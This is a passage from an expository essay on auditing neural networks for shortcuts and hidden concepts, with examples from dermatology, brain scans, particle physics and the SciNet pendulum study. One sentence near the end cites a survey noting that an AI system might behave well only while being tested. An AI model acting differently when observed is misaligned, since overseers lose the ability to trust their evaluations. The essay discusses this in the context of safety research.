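3. For each layer, work out how much of the variation in the activations each artifact and each diagnosis accounts for, and how much is left over.
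4. Follow these shares from the early layers to the output.
5. Test the network on photographs without the suspicious artifact, to see whether it really does worse.

The third step needs a rule for dividing the variation that two concepts share. Suppose that, along one direction in a layer, the lens alone accounts for 40% of the variation, melanoma alone for 30%, and the two together for 45%. The method credits the stronger concept first, so it attributes 40% to the lens and only the additional 5% to melanoma.

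The early layers of both the clean network and the one with the shortcut contained information about the lens, as expected, since the lens was in the pictures. The clean network had filtered it out by the later layers, but in the other network it remained important all the way to the output. Across ten networks, the lens's share at the output rose from about zero to 43% as the researchers added it to more of the training melanomas. The fifth step gave consistent results, with removal of the lens lowering accuracy by 0.2 percentage points when it had been on 10% of the training melanomas and by 7.0 points when it had been on 90%.

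The researchers then audited the clean network with photographs in which the lens and melanoma appeared together more and more often. This network could not have learned the shortcut. The new method gave the lens less than 1% of the importance every time, while the probe gave it up to 12%.

Rane and colleagues also audited a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Their method pointed to sex as the main influence on the output. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were no longer correlated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked several other concepts highly too, so it gave less guidance about what to balance in the new data.

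In simulated pictures where the researchers knew the right answers, the method misplaced 22% of the importance in one layer and 34% in another, though the best of seven other methods misplaced 39% and 52%. It can also miss concepts that a layer represents nonlinearly. The auditor should therefore treat its results as suggestions to test, as in the fifth step. The method identifies concepts but not units, because it divides up the activity of a whole layer.

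Its most serious limit is that it can't find a concept missing from the list. In a network that estimated people's ages from brain scans, the person's actual age and 30 other concepts left about 22% of the variation in the output unexplained. Some of this may be noise, some may come from a shortcut nobody thought of, and some could reflect something real about brains for which people don't yet have a concept.

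### The Actually Smart Hans Problem

Boge calls this last possibility the Actually Smart Hans Problem. A network may succeed by using features that occur throughout a large body of data and are a sound basis for prediction, but that people can't easily recognise. Researchers would then have accurate predictions but lack the concepts to understand them or build their own theory.

As an example of success without understanding, he mentions AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, about two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as experiments. He quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who wrote that AlphaFold "hasn't directly increased our understanding of how protein sequence relates to structure". But this doesn't show that AlphaFold relies on an unknown feature, since it may combine a great many familiar ones.

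A network that has found a real regularity (a "smart Hans") at first looks just like one that uses a shortcut (a "clever Hans"), because both rely on something we don't recognise. Only new data can tell them apart. A real regularity should still hold at another hospital or with another camera, where a shortcut will probably fail.

Boge thinks the problem is worse if networks have only proxies, because a network with real concepts could explain its discoveries to us. At the time, he had Google's PaLM in mind and doubted that its explanations were reliable. Language models have since become much better at explaining things, but this doesn't help with a network that outputs only the shape of a protein.

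### Rediscovering mass

Boge's evidence that networks find important features by themselves comes from physics, where people already had the concepts. Many particles decay before they reach a detector, so physicists have to work out what was there from the products. If a particle decayed into B and C, they can calculate its mass m from

m² = (E<sub>B</sub> + E<sub>C</sub>)² − |**p**<sub>B</sub> + **p**<sub>C</sub>|²,

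where E is energy and **p** is momentum.

Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, simulated collisions that produced hypothetical heavy Higgs bosons and others that produced pairs of top quarks. Both leave the same kinds of decay products. They trained networks to tell the two apart. Some networks received 21 basic measurements, such as momenta, some received masses that physicists calculate from these measurements, and some received both. The table gives the chance that a network ranked a random Higgs collision above a random top-quark collision, so guessing would score 0.5.

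| | Basic measurements | Calculated masses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The shallow network did much better when it also received the masses. The deep network hardly improved, which suggests that it had already extracted most of the useful information they contain.

The deep network also did better with the basic measurements than with the masses alone. Boge thinks this makes the connection between the masses and the network's success less clear. But it may be better evidence for his problem than the result he emphasises, because it means the network used something in the measurements that the physicists' variables had left out. We can't tell from the scores whether this was a single feature that deserves a name or many small details.

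Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, went further by removing one variable's information from the data. They called this *planing*, after the woodworking tool. If 900 collisions have a mass in one range and 10 in the next, each of the 900 gets a weight of 1/900 and each of the 10 a weight of 1/10, so both ranges count equally. Once both kinds of collision are weighted this way, mass no longer helps to distinguish them.

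The researchers applied the method to simulated collisions that produced electrons and positrons, either through a new heavy particle or through a photon. In the simplest version, where mass was the only difference, a deep network scored 0.989 on the original data and 0.494 after planing. In a second version, the new particle also affected the directions of the electron and positron. After planing for mass, a simple network with no hidden layers still scored 0.627. When they also planed for the difference in direction, it scored 0.524 and a deep network scored 0.532, both close to guessing.

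Chang and colleagues trained new networks on the planed data, although Boge writes that they took the information away from the network after training. The experiment therefore shows that the data contain nothing of much use beyond what planing removed, so the original network must have relied on something closely tied to mass. It doesn't show that any unit tracked mass. Boge thinks that removing the right units would probably have had the same effect as planing, but nobody tried this in the experiment.

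### Reading the pendulum's constants

SciNet gives more direct evidence about what is inside a network, since two of its three middle units matched the constants of a simulated pendulum. The motion of such a pendulum follows

x″ + (b/m) x′ + (k/m) x = 0,

where x is its position, m its mass, b the damping constant and k the spring constant. The dashes stand for rates of change. To show the match, the researchers plotted each unit's activation against b and k.

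As Boge points out, they could do this easily only because they already knew which variables to plot. They had a theory of pendulums and the values of both constants for every simulation. Without these, they would have had three columns of numbers, one of which barely varied, and nothing to compare them with.

SciNet could also have stored the same information differently. One unit might have tracked how quickly the swings die away, b/2m, and another how often the pendulum swings, which depends on both constants. The predictions would have been just as good, but neither plot would have shown the spring constant by itself. A physicist would soon have recognised the two quantities, but someone who had never studied pendulums might not have.

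Still, Boge may be too pessimistic about what such a person could learn. She could change one unit's activation by hand and look at the predicted motion. If the swings died away sooner whenever she raised the activation, she could form a rough concept of damping without having had one before. This would be much harder in a network with thousands of units that each affect many things, or one whose predictions are hard to picture. Boge seems right to doubt that the concepts of a new quantum theory would be obvious from SciNet's units.

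### Criteria, whole models and named features

Freiesleben wants researchers to make claims about units that evidence could refute. He says he would accept that a network's units represent human concepts if they were active for instances of those concepts (coactivation) and played the concepts' part in the prediction (functional role). He thinks this standard also matters outside research, because some tools already give users explanations based on the assumption that units represent human concepts.

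The two conditions are sensible, but researchers need to add numbers before they can conclude that a unit fails them. Freiesleben criticizes the 4% cut-off in network dissection but doesn't say how active a unit must be or how much damage its removal must do. The road authority could define failure in advance by requiring the snow unit to find 90% of snowy roads in the authority's own pictures, with false alarms on no more than 5% of the others.

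Another approach is to explain the network as a whole rather than its individual units. This fits a view that Freiesleben and colleagues defended in 2022, that networks represent only conditional probabilities and not concepts in individual units. We measure how the probability of "horse" changes when we remove the tag, without asking which unit responded to it. The strongest argument for this approach is that it works, since none of the faults described above was found through a named unit. It is therefore a good place for an auditor to start. But it reveals only the faults that her pictures trigger, and it doesn't show which part of the network to repair.

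Designing a network around named concepts may not avoid these difficulties. Freiesleben mentions concept bottleneck models, which learn to report concepts that people have chosen, but notes that their training data must be labeled for all of these concepts. *ConceptSMILE* adds that the part of such a network meant for one concept can also carry other information that helps with the prediction, so the names may still be misleading.

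Many researchers still look for named features in ordinary networks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that behavioural tests may not be enough for safety, for instance if an AI system behaves well only while being tested. A simpler reason to look for such features in image networks is that removing CLIP's text channels corrected a fault that would otherwise have affected every classifier built on those channels, and that experiments like SciNet offer some hope of learning a new concept from a network. The survey also reports that researchers are calling for reproducible and falsifiable claims, which is close to what Freiesleben asks for.
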